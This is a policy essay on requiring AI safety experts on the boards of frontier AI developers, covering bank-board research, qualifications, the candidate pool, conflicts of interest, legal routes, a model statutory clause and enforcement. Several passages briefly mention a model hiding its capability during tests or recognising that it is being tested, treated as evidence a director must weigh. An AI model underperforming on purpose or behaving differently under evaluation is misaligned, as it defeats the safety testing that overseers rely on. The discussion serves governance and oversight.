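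A rule can also avoid relying on one person, as India's does by setting a standard for every member of a bank's technology committee. If a board has two experts and they disagree, the other directors have to listen to their reasons. Stulz and colleagues found some evidence that American banks with more financial expertise on the full board were less likely to have a separate risk committee before the law required one, perhaps because those directors could discuss risk together.

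The board's procedures can also help. The board could require an expert director to explain in writing why a test is or isn't convincing, and require the full board to vote on the release. The other directors would remain legally responsible for their votes, as the SEC intended in its cybersecurity proposal. They could notice that the expert hadn't addressed the tester's memo even if they didn't understand every detail.

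Low conflict on a board is hard to interpret. Stulz and colleagues (2022) asked how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5, and the average answer was 1.7. Some chairs said they and the managers settled most issues before the meeting, which may be efficient or may mean that the committee rarely presses a point. Only one of the 19 chairs had ever been a chief risk officer.

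### What carries over to frontier AI

Most of the bank studies measure risk to shareholders, through stock prices, profits or bad loans, and these measures would miss much of the harm from AI. A model that helped someone attack a hospital's computers might barely affect its developer's stock price, so the directors could have judged the risk to shareholders well despite the harm to the public. The finding of Minton and colleagues is therefore a warning for AI companies too. Expert directors may help a company take profitable risks more skilfully, which strengthens the case for giving them a duty to the public.

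The disappointing results for compulsory bank committees apply less directly to AI companies. Before Dodd-Frank, banks already had supervisors, decades of data on losses and fairly standard ways to measure most of their risks, so there may have been little for another committee to add. AI developers have much less of this, so an expert who can judge whether a test is informative may make more difference. But experts are more likely to disagree about AI than about loan losses, which makes it harder for them to persuade their colleagues.

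The German study is probably closer to the situation at some AI developers, because the worst boards it examined lacked basic knowledge of their own business. The directors of Alphabet and Meta know far more about computers than Saxony's politicians knew about finance, but none of them has made a career in AI safety. However, the German study is also the one in which the effect of expertise is hardest to separate from other causes.

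Researchers cannot simply repeat these studies on AI developers by counting disasters. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and expert directors would halve it. Five developers without experts would have about a 61% chance of getting through ten years with no catastrophe, and five with experts would have about a 78% chance. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of whether expert directors help. To detect the difference reliably, a study would need more than 9,000 company-years of data, split evenly between companies with and without them. Five developers would take over 1,800 years to produce that much data.

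Testing the steps by which an expert might prevent a disaster would be much quicker. Researchers could give the same mock board paper to directors with and without a background in AI safety, hide a flaw in it such as the unconvincing 5% test result, and compare how many of each notice it. A few hundred volunteers would be enough to detect a moderate difference. Researchers could also put the directors into groups, with one expert in some and none in others, to see whether the expert's colleagues stop asking questions.

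An experiment like this cannot show whether a real board would delay a profitable launch, or whether managers would obey the board. To learn that, researchers would need records of what safety committees asked for and what happened next, like the quarterly reports that California's electricity companies file.

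## Who would qualify as an AI safety expert, and could they be independent?

Researchers would have to decide who counts as an AI safety expert before they could compare expert directors with others. Lawmakers would have to decide this too, and the most detailed proposal for a law leaves the question open.

### A committee of three experts

Fan and Nguyen would require every AI startup to have a board committee of three independent AI safety experts. To help startups find these experts, the two suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, a trade group for startup investors, publish a frequently updated list of researchers who want to be considered.

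Besides overseeing safety audits, the committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board and set up a structure for holding managers to it. It would also keep up with AI's risks and benefits to the company, with help from internal and external experts. Fan and Nguyen add responsibilities for "superalignment", which means keeping humans in control of AI that is far more capable than they are, but do not specify these responsibilities. They also do not give the committee the power to stop a release.

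Fan and Nguyen do not define an AI safety expert or name anyone to check whether a candidate is one. Anyone could join a list of people who would like to be considered, and the list's host would represent investors who may lose money when a committee delays a product. They also do not define independence for these experts. A researcher at a rival lab, for example, has no tie to the startup but works for its competitor. It is also unclear which companies count as AI startups. The article mostly discusses developers of large general-purpose models, but a five-person company that builds a chatbot for dentists might also need three experts.

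### Bills that test outsiders instead

The main American proposals of 2026 set qualifications for outside inspectors of AI developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the audit's result.

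The largest developers would also need a federally licensed independent verification organization to judge whether the framework is good enough. To get a license, an applicant would submit its testing methods and its staff's technical qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Officials could consult expert panels before issuing a license, and would have to revoke it if new technology made the organization's methods obsolete.

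Anthropic's draft federal bill would also require regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require independent verification and make major developers devote a set percentage of their research to safety. Neither summary mentions qualifications for directors. OpenAI supports the outside audits in the FRONTIER Act but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November.

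There is a good case for putting the expertise in a verification organization. It can employ specialists in cyberattacks, biology and model behavior, and replace them as methods change, whereas a director is one person with limited time. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes that the bill licenses such organizations instead of writing technical standards into law. But the board still has to decide what to do with the verifier's report, and verifiers would recruit from the same small group of people as boards.

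### Three tests and four candidates

A law could define expertise by a director's credentials, years of relevant experience, or ability to assess safety evidence. Four hypothetical candidates illustrate how much this choice affects who qualifies.

- An alignment researcher, aged 31, has no doctorate. She has spent four years studying how models behave when they detect a test, and has never managed more than two people.
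- A security chief has a bachelor's degree and 20 years' experience of defending a cloud computing company against hackers.
- A nuclear safety regulator has a doctorate in engineering. He spent 25 years deciding whether reactor operators had shown their plants to be safe, and has never worked on AI.
- A bank risk officer has an MBA, 18 years in risk management and a certificate from a six-week course on AI governance.

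Suppose the credentials test accepts a doctorate in a technical subject or a certificate in AI governance. The experience test requires seven years in AI safety, security or risk management, a threshold taken from India's rule for the chair of a bank's technology committee. In the ability test, candidates have an afternoon to read management's paper on the model that succeeded in two of 40 attempted cyberattacks, read the tester's dissenting memo, and write down what the results show and what else they would need to know. Examiners grade the answers without seeing the candidates' names.

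| Candidate | Credentials | Seven years' experience | Ability to assess the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Security chief | Fails | Passes | Probably passes, but may miss what the memo implies |
| Nuclear safety regulator | Passes | Passes | Probably passes, with some instruction in AI |
| Bank risk officer | Passes | Passes | Probably fails |

If the seat is meant for judging safety tests, the credentials test gives the worst results. It excludes the researcher, who knows most about the problem in the memo, and the security chief, but admits the banker because of a six-week course. The European Union uses a more flexible version for the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act. According to the European Commission, candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience in a field such as model evaluation, risk assessment or cybersecurity. The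 researcher and the security chief could qualify under that wording, but only if the selectors recognise the value of their experience.

Years of experience are easier to check, but they are a poor measure of expertise in a young field. Counting only years in AI safety would exclude all four candidates and most of the field. On one rough estimate, the number of people in technical AI safety has grown by about 21% a year. If so, at most about 26% of the people working in it now were already doing so seven years ago. The broader version in the table admits the banker, who is the weakest of the four at this task.

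The nuclear regulator is harder to classify. Regulators like him read safety cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. For frontier AI, a developer typically argues that the model cannot do the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to try. The regulator would see that the 5% result supports only the first argument, and that this argument fails if the model was hiding its ability. He would need someone like the researcher to tell him how to check whether it was.

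An ability test makes the fewest mistakes about who can judge evidence. But it would also admit a researcher who judges evidence well and gives in when a chief executive objects. Eminent candidates may refuse to sit an exam, and companies could coach the ones they prefer. The people who write and grade it may also favor candidates who share their views. A less awkward version would ask candidates to write a critique of another developer's published safety report. Anyone could then read the critique, including investors and regulators.

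The banker might still be useful for questions about procedure, such as who set the 10% limit. A rule for the whole committee could require at least one member to pass the ability test and another to have years of experience running or regulating a dangerous business. Fan and Nguyen's rule might exclude both the banker and the regulator.

### How many people could serve?

Nobody keeps an official register of AI safety experts. An informal count from 2025, based mostly on organisations' staff pages and published work, estimated the equivalent of about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety and 500 on related policy, governance and advocacy. Its figures for each organisation were partly guesses. Earlier versions had missed people, so the true total could be up to twice as high.

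The table starts from that count and removes people who are too junior, have conflicts of interest or do not want the job. Only the first row is based on data. The percentages are assumptions, and readers can substitute their own.

| Step | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 1,100 (the 2025 count) | 1,400 (the count plus a year's growth) | 2,200 (the count doubled) |
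| Share with enough knowledge and seniority for a board | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Share of those without a serious conflict of interest | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Share of those willing to serve | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Available candidates | 7 | 32 | 106 |

The number of experts needed depends on which companies the law covers. Fan and Nguyen's rule would require 15 if it covered the five developers that signed the White House Accord, and 36 if it covered the twelve companies that, according to Stelling and colleagues, had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025. If it covered 500 startups, it would require 1,500, more than the middle estimate for the size of the whole field.

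Companies could not solve the problem by sharing experts, because American antitrust law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing corporations. On the middle estimate, the five developers would therefore have about two candidates for each seat, and the twelve companies would be a few people short. On the low estimate, even the five could not fill their committees. Boards would also have less choice than two candidates per seat suggests, because they need people who can work together and who know about different dangers.

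The EU has found dozens of knowledgeable people willing to accept a public role that requires independence from every AI provider, which gives some reason for optimism. In June 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts to the AI Act panel, three of them from one German institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. However, the panel also includes experts on industry and on AI's effects on society. Its members only advise, and some would be too junior for a board or would not want legal responsibility for a company. Those who did join an AI developer's board would presumably have to leave the panel.

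New laws may worsen the shortage before easing it. Becker's bill would push developers to hire more safety researchers, and the FRONTIER Act would create jobs for them at auditors and verification organizations. Both would attract people to the field, but a student who enters it in 2027 will not be ready to serve on a board for some years.

Lawmakers could reduce the demand much faster by reserving one seat per committee for someone from AI safety and the rest for people who know security or risk management. The five developers would then need five people from AI safety and the twelve companies would need twelve, both well within the middle estimate. The security chief, the regulator and the banker would be candidates for the other seats, and their professions are far larger than AI safety.

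### Ties to the companies and their rivals

The calculation assumes that half of the suitable people have no serious conflict of interest, but people disagree about what counts as serious. OpenAI's tax filing for 2018 listed eight voting directors, six of them independent, but Fan and Nguyen could identify only seven directors at the end of that year, and only four who did not work for the company. For 2020, they counted five independent directors, one more than the filing listed.

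The history of OpenAI's board shows how easily knowledgeable people acquire conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker associated with Holden Karnofsky, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Karnofsky joined the board and, with another director, oversaw OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Elon Musk had left in 2018, officially to avoid a conflict of interest, though journalists reported a dispute over control. Reid Hoffman left in 2023. All three directors had, or soon acquired, an interest in another company that needed the same kind of knowledge.

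Owning shares creates the most obvious conflict of interest. If a director who used to work for a developer still holds $5 million of its stock, and a two-month delay would lower the price by 2%, the delay would cost that director $100,000. The director could still count as independent under stock exchange rules. An expert who owns shares in a rival has the opposite incentive, because a delay may make those shares more valuable. That expert might vote for caution for personal gain, and colleagues might discount a sound warning because of the shares.

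Former employees may also find it hard to judge friends or a safety method they helped invent. University researchers may depend on a company for grants, free computing time or early access to its models, and the company can withdraw any of these without explanation. A consultant who advises several developers may hope for more work from all of them. These ties are weaker than a salary, but they are common among people who study the newest models, so a rule that banned all such ties would exclude many of the best candidates.

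It is hard for an expert to be both independent and up to date because the companies control access to what an expert needs to know. Their employees can test a model months before its release, examine its training and see failed experiments. Outsiders mostly see the finished product and whatever the company publishes. Stelling and colleagues, for example, scored the twelve companies on 65 criteria using the companies' published frameworks, and acknowledged that the commitments in these documents may not match what the companies do. An outsider who wants to know more usually has to work with a company on its terms.

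Paul Christiano knows the industry unusually well because he has worked for OpenAI, for the government and as a trustee overseeing Anthropic. A strict rule about past ties might disqualify him, although his public warnings about OpenAI suggest that he is willing to criticise it. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, comes from a university, so an academic with the right specialty can also do the job.

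### Divestment, waiting periods and cash pay

A candidate who holds shares in an AI company can remove the clearest conflict by selling them. This is harder if the company is private, because employees can often sell only when the company arranges it, and the candidate might have to give up a large future gain for a part-time job. A blind trust, in which a manager controls a person's investments without telling them what it holds, does not help much at first, because a director who puts in $5 million of one company's stock knows it is there until the manager sells it. A law could give new directors a year to sell their shares and bar them from voting on releases until they do.

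A cooling-off period would keep former employees off the board for some years. The Fed's rule for large banks makes former employees wait three years before they can chair the risk committee. That is reasonable in banking, where loans and interest rates work much as they did three years earlier, but a long wait does more harm in AI because knowledge goes out of date faster. Suppose half of what an expert knows about current models becomes useless every 18 months. The expert would still have about 63% of that knowledge after one year, but only 25% after three. Nobody has measured the real rate, but at any plausible rate a long wait removes much of the reason for choosing an insider. One year without any pay or contract from the company, combined with the sale of all shares, seems a better compromise.

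Directors could also receive cash instead of stock, so that they would not profit from a launch. But a large fee can also make a director less independent. A professor who earns $150,000 a year and receives another $300,000 for sitting on a board has a strong reason to please the people who can vote them off. A smaller fee would help, but fewer people would be willing to serve. A single fixed term would remove the incentive to please whoever decides on reappointment, but the company would lose directors just as they had learned how it worked.

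Experts can at least make public any conflicts of interest they cannot remove. Members of the EU's expert panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. A director's declaration could cover grants, computing credits, family ties and shares in any AI developer. Colleagues could then ask a conflicted director to stay out of a particular vote, though disclosure would not make that director impartial. Recusal works for occasional conflicts, but if a director would have to leave whenever the committee discusses the company's main product, someone else should have the seat.

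Funding from sources other than companies can also cause disagreement. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the kind of independent verification in the FRONTIER Act, relies on philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including AI labs. This protects it from pressure by the companies it wants others to inspect, but some critics think a few philanthropists already have too much influence over what AI safety means.

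### Whose idea of safety?

These critics are often thinking of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. Fan and Nguyen worry about its influence on AI companies and trace its connections to them in an appendix. But the committee they propose would have special responsibility for superalignment, and many of the leading researchers on that problem have worked with people or money from the movement. Fan and Nguyen do not explain how a startup could find three such experts without increasing the movement's influence.

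Some people fear that the requirement would entrench one school of thought, which is a reasonable concern about small committees. If established experts decide who else is an expert, they will tend to approve people who ask the same questions. Three directors from the same circle might all examine whether a model could escape human control and miss that it gives dangerous medical advice. Technologists who think the fear of losing control is confused would object more strongly, because the law would give votes on their products to people whose basic premise they reject.

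Supporters can reply that a safety committee needs people who take the danger seriously enough to look for it, just as an audit committee needs people who believe fraud is possible. Researchers who share a funder also do not necessarily agree with each other. Excluding everyone with a link to effective altruism would shrink the pool of candidates. If half of the 32 people in the middle estimate had such a link, only 16 would remain for 15 seats.

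Governments have not settled on one meaning either. The FRONTIER Act, an American bill, focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The European Commission's (2025) rules for the EU's panel accept technical or "sociotechnical" expertise, including knowledge of fundamental rights and equality. An economist who studies biased hiring software might therefore qualify as an expert under the EU's rules but have little to contribute to a committee set up to prevent catastrophes as the FRONTIER Act defines them.

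Before the Commission chose the panel, the Tech Policy Press opinion article *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argued for members as specialised in advanced AI as possible, especially independent evaluators who had uncovered what models could do. It criticised earlier European expert groups for consisting of AI generalists who were too far from the newest developments. A committee with three seats has to choose between such evaluators and people who study discrimination, while a panel with 60 seats can include both.

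Lawmakers can make that choice less arbitrary by naming the harms the committee must prevent. If the law is about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, it should require people who can judge evidence about those dangers. Whether candidates qualify should depend on whether they can find the flaw in the 5% result in a written critique, not on whether they are skeptics or famous advocates of caution. Other laws can deal with discrimination and privacy, which may not need the same committee.

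### How quickly does the knowledge become dated?

An expert's understanding of evidence and incentives will last much longer than their knowledge of particular methods. Two successes in 40 attempts will still be weak evidence in 2036, and people will still have motives to present a test favorably. But methods can become outdated. A director in 2026 might ask whether testers had read a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test. That question would be little use if later models reasoned mostly in a form people could not read, and the director would need to know what testers could do instead.

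The public bodies that rely on AI experts already allow for changes in methods. Members of the EU's panel serve renewable two-year terms. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year. A company could reassess its designated expert every two years by requiring a new written critique of a recent safety report. With only a one-time test, a director would remain qualified on paper long after the methods had changed. Colleagues who deferred to that director might be worse off than if they had known they had no expert.

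Serving on the board could keep a director's knowledge up to date, because the director would see test results that outsiders do not. But those results would be from one company and mostly pass through its managers, so the director might come to accept the company's methods as normal. Regular meetings with outside evaluators would help, if the company's confidentiality rules let the director discuss testing methods with them.

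## How could a requirement be imposed and enforced?

Lawmakers who agreed on a definition of an AI safety expert would still need a legal way to put one on a board. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI by the think tank CSIS, found four duties common to all nine: developers must write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. None of these duties concerns who sits on the board. CSIS also found that the strictest state proposals had failed while milder ones became law. Legislators in California and New York dropped mandatory outside audits from the bills that became SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and companies would probably resist a rule about their directors at least as strongly as one about audits.

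### Six legal routes

| Route | Companies it reaches | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| State corporate law | Companies that incorporated in the state, listed or private | Mainly shareholders, through the courts |
| State safety law or license condition | Large developers that do business in the state | The state's attorney general or a regulator |
| Federal safety law or license condition | Large developers anywhere in the country | A federal agency and the Justice Department |
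| Stock exchange listing rule | Companies with shares on that exchange | The exchange, which can remove a company's shares from trading |
| Securities disclosure | Companies that file reports with the SEC | The SEC, and investors who sue over false statements |
| Settlement | One company at a time | The regulator or attorney general who negotiated it, often with a court |

Fan and Nguyen's proposal relies on state corporate law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta all incorporated in Delaware, so one amendment there could cover four of the five developers that signed the White House Accord. But companies can leave Delaware, as SpaceX did when it reincorporated in Texas in 2024. Delaware gets a large part of its budget from incorporations, so it has little reason to drive companies away. Enforcement would also be weak. Shareholders could ask a court to order the company to appoint an expert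 to its board, but they often gain from an early launch and so may not want to sue. A member of the public harmed by a model could not bring such a case.

A state safety law can apply to developers wherever they are incorporated. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Its stricter duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and legislators could add a requirement to have an expert director to those duties. SB 53 already makes the commitments in a developer's safety framework binding, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised in its framework to keep a safety expert on its board would have a legal duty to do so, at least until it revised the framework.

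Congress could impose a requirement on every large developer at once, as it did with banks, and federal law overrides conflicting state corporate law. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act mentions no duty concerning boards. However, the bill would require large developers, defined as companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, to cover internal governance in their safety frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for each part of a framework, and might try to use that power to require an expert director. A company would surely reply that Congress would have mentioned directors if it had meant to regulate them.

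A settlement can be quicker and more detailed than a law, because the company agrees to it. But a regulator can get one only when it has something the company wants. Delaware and California had that leverage over OpenAI in 2025, and they could have added a term requiring some members of its safety committee to know about AI safety.

### What the courts allow

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders. This keeps different states from imposing conflicting rules on the same board. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply a California statute on shareholder voting to a Delaware company, although the statute covered the company by its terms. California could face a similar legal challenge if it directly ordered Delaware companies based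 in San Francisco to elect an expert to their boards.

The doctrine is a weaker objection when a state makes board expertise a condition of carrying out a dangerous activity. Nevada's gaming regulators can investigate a casino company's directors and reject unsuitable ones, wherever the company is incorporated. California's certificates for electricity companies also depend on directors' experience. A state could similarly bar companies from training or selling frontier models there unless they have an expert on the board. A company without one would still have a valid board under Delaware law, but it would lose permission to operate in that state. It could object that the rule burdened interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court took a narrow view of that objection in 2023, when it upheld California's standards for pork from other states.

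Securities law gives regulators less power to impose such a requirement. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an SEC rule that barred exchanges from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' voting rights. The court held that Congress had not given the SEC power over how companies distribute voting rights. It worried that the SEC could otherwise create a federal corporate law by controlling access to the stock market. On that reasoning, the SEC could not order exchanges to require safety experts on boards without new authority from Congress. Congress has granted such authority before, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made an independent audit committee a condition of listing.

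An exchange can also propose its own rule, but the SEC has to find it consistent with the Securities Exchange Act. In 2021 the SEC approved Nasdaq rules on board diversity. The rules would have required most Nasdaq-listed companies to publish figures on their directors' sex, race and sexual orientation, and to either have at least two directors from underrepresented groups or explain why they did not. In December 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the approval by nine votes to eight. The majority found that the rules had too little connection to the act's purposes, such as preventing fraud and manipulation, and said that disclosure was not a purpose in itself.

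A rule on safety experts would be easier to defend, because a disaster with a model could ruin shareholders and an expert might catch a false safety claim before the company published it. The Fifth Circuit might still answer that many kinds of director can prevent losses, and an opponent based in Texas could choose to bring the case there. The court's earlier decision concerned an exchange's rule, so it does not directly limit the SEC's own power to require disclosure.

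### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

By early December 2026, no federal statute generally overrode state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump issued an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that neither the president nor an agency can override a state law this way. The courts have not settled the question.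 The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it with a milder one before any judge ruled.

Informal pressure may have been more effective. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

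A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override fewer state rules but has no expiry date. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports.

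A state rule that only requires a developer to have an expert director seems to fall outside all three. It would be harder for the state to check compliance, because the bill before the U.S. House defines auditing to include outside assessments of whether a developer obeys rules on catastrophic risk. The bill also covers any approval that a state makes a condition of training or releasing a model. A state might therefore be able to require an expert but not to interview the expert or issue a certificate like the one California gives electricity companies. The bill exempts general laws that do not target AI developers, but this requirement would target them.

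The bill went to two House committees in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte's support, so that it overrides only state laws less strict than its own rules. A state expertise requirement would probably survive that version, though a court might have to decide whether a rule about directors is stricter than a federal rule about audits. President Trump could also veto the bill.

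The technology industry wants one national standard. At a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the trade group leader Matt Schruers warned that states could define AI products differently and leave companies unsure what to do. This argument is especially strong for boards, because a company can sell different products in different states but has only one board, which would have to meet every state's definition of an expert at once. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected at the same debate to a three-year federal override because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". A federal expertise requirement would address Schruers's concern, but if Congress overrides state rules on boards without adopting its own, neither the states nor the federal government will require board expertise.

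### A model clause

The clause below could go into a federal or state safety law or, with some changes, into a settlement. It would cover the large developers subject to SB 53's stricter duties.

1. Seat. The developer must have at least one designated expert on the board that has the final say over releasing its models, and on that board's safety committee. The expert has a full vote on both.
2. Qualifications. The expert must have worked professionally on AI safety research or on testing or securing AI models. Within the past two years, the expert must also have written a public critique of a developer's safety report that assesses the strength of its evidence.
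3. Independence. For a year before joining, the expert must have had no pay or contract from the developer, its affiliates or its controlling owner. The expert must sell any shares in AI developers within a year of joining and may not vote on releases until then. The developer pays the expert a fixed cash fee.
4. Access. The expert may speak privately with any safety employee and read complete test results, including dissenting opinions, as soon as managers can. Nobody may punish an employee for speaking to the expert.
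5. Vacancies. The developer must tell the regulator within five working days if the seat becomes empty, and must fill it within 90 days.
6. Removal. The expert serves a single term of four years. Nobody may remove the expert earlier except for serious misconduct, inability to serve or loss of the required independence, and the developer must give the regulator written reasons.

In the earlier example, the fourth part would let the expert read the tester's memo and call her before the board met. The sixth part would often conflict with Delaware law, which usually lets shareholders remove a director without giving a reason. A federal law could override that rule. A settlement could instead require the company to stagger its directors' terms, since Delaware normally protects directors with staggered terms from such removal.

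### How four kinds of company could comply in form only

A developer controlled by a nonprofit has two boards, the nonprofit's and the company's. If the nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release, the clause puts the expert on that committee. But the company's directors could set the testing budget and promise customers a launch date long before the committee votes. The expert would see a nearly finished product and face great pressure to approve it. A right to attend the company's board meetings, like the one OpenAI gives its safety committee's chair, would help the expert object earlier. Sitting on both boards would also give the expert a vote on the budget, but would involve them in the company's commercial decisions.

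Where a trust chooses some of a company's directors, it could give one of its seats to a well-qualified expert. The trustees might choose well, especially if they own no shares in the company. But the expert would have no vote on releases if the company's rules let the chief executive decide on them and merely inform the board. A requirement for expertise on the board assumes that the board has the final say, so the law would also need to require the safety committee's approval for any release or internal use of a model above a set level of danger.

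A listed group can run its AI laboratory as a subsidiary whose directors are all group executives. It could add an expert to the subsidiary's board and claim to comply, while the parent company made the important decisions. The clause is meant to prevent this by applying the requirement to the parent's board when that board has the final say. But the expert might then sit on an audit committee that spends 20 minutes a quarter on AI. The law should require a separate safety committee and treat the whole group as one developer. The FRONTIER Act already counts affiliates' revenue and spending to determine which developers are large.

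Founder-controlled companies are the hardest case. A founder with most of the votes could appoint a friend who meets every part of the clause, or a respected researcher who thinks the dangers are exaggerated. The fixed term would stop the founder from dismissing a troublesome expert. But the founder could add loyal members to the safety committee, and the other directors would still need the founder's votes to keep their seats.

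A law could limit this by making the founder choose the expert from a list drawn up by an outside scientific body. It could also let the expert report an urgent danger directly to the regulator. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require its licensed verification organizations to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Managers might be less open with a director who could go to the regulator, but the expert's vote alone is unlikely to stop anything at a founder-controlled company.

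### Notices, interviews and penalties

Under a workable system, the developer would notify the regulator at least 30 days before appointing an expert and send a résumé, the written critique and a declaration of interests. The regulator would publish all three, leaving out private details such as home addresses. During the 30 days, officials could interview the candidate about a test result like the one in the earlier example. If they did not object in writing by the deadline, the appointment would go ahead.

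The regulator would need interviewers who could judge the answers. It could borrow them from a public testing body. Candidates are scarce, and someone appointed in a rush could serve for four years, so the regulator should also be able to extend the 90-day deadline for filling a vacancy once, by perhaps 60 days, if the company showed that it had made serious offers.

A law whose only penalty was closing the developer would be hard to enforce, because closure would be an absurd response to one empty seat. Small fines would not work well either. The FRONTIER Act's fines for breaking its ordinary duties reach $1 million per violation per day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine would be about 0.7% of its revenue. Leaving the seat empty for a year would cost $365 million, much less than the billion dollars a two-month delay would cost in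 the earlier example. SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation would matter even less if a court counted the empty seat as one violation.

Penalties could instead increase in stages. The regulator would first publish a notice that the company had missed the deadline, then impose a daily fine that rises with the company's revenue. After another 90 days, the regulator could bar the company from releasing a more capable model until it filled the seat. Existing products would stay on sale, so customers would lose little, but the company would have a strong reason to recruit.

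The company should be able to challenge these penalties, and the FRONTIER Act's procedure for emergency orders is a useful template. The Secretary of Commerce would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before restricting a model, except in the most urgent cases. An empty board seat is not urgent enough to justify skipping the notice. Under the Act, a temporary order would expire within 45 days, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing.

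### Could officials use the power to favor their allies?

A regulator that can reject directors can also use that power to reward friends and punish critics. Even without it, an administration can have considerable influence over a board, as events at the chipmaker Nvidia showed in November 2026. Chief executive Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and five days later the board said it did not intend to reinstate him. Lau and colleagues report that the board reversed its decision by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed the directors.

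*Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a report that Trump phoned a board meeting to argue for Huang. Nvidia said that input from senior officials had made it confident that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do" (PBS News, *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress as lawmakers move forward*, 2026). The directors may also have had commercial reasons to reinstate him, since the share price rose by more than 30% that day. But Nvidia needed the government's permission to sell advanced chips to China, which gave the directors another reason to listen to Trump.

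AI developers also have reason to listen to the administration. In June 2026 it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by the advocacy group ARI, calls this a "de facto" licensing scheme and argues that penalties should not depend on "political whims". If officials also had to approve directors, they could delay a critic's appointment for months or approve a donor's friend without proper scrutiny. The second abuse would be harder to correct, because a company can sue over a rejection but hardly anyone would have legal standing to challenge an approval.

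The notice system limits both abuses. The company chooses the candidate, and the regulator can object only on the grounds in the clause. If it doesn't respond, the candidate is accepted. Anyone can read the published critique and see whether a well-connected expert understands the subject. The law could also require the regulator to publish any message from a politician about a candidate.

The FRONTIER Act has another safeguard worth copying. Its emergency orders would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. A similar provision for directors would make it riskier for an official to call the board and then threaten it.

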